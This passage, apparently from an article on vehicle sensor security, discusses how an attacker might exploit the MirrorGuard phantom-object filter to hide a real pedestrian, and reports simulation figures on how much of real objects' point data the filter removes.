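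An attacker may also use the defence itself to hide a hazard, because a roadside board could make MirrorGuard delay or discard points from a real person. Bouferroum and colleagues tested part of this risk by placing real objects next to the phantom in simulation. The filter removed at most 7.2 percent of a pedestrian's points and 1.2 percent of a car's, which should leave both easy to detect. They did not test whether the 0.6-second delay would make the car using the filter hit a pedestrian who stepped out beside the board.
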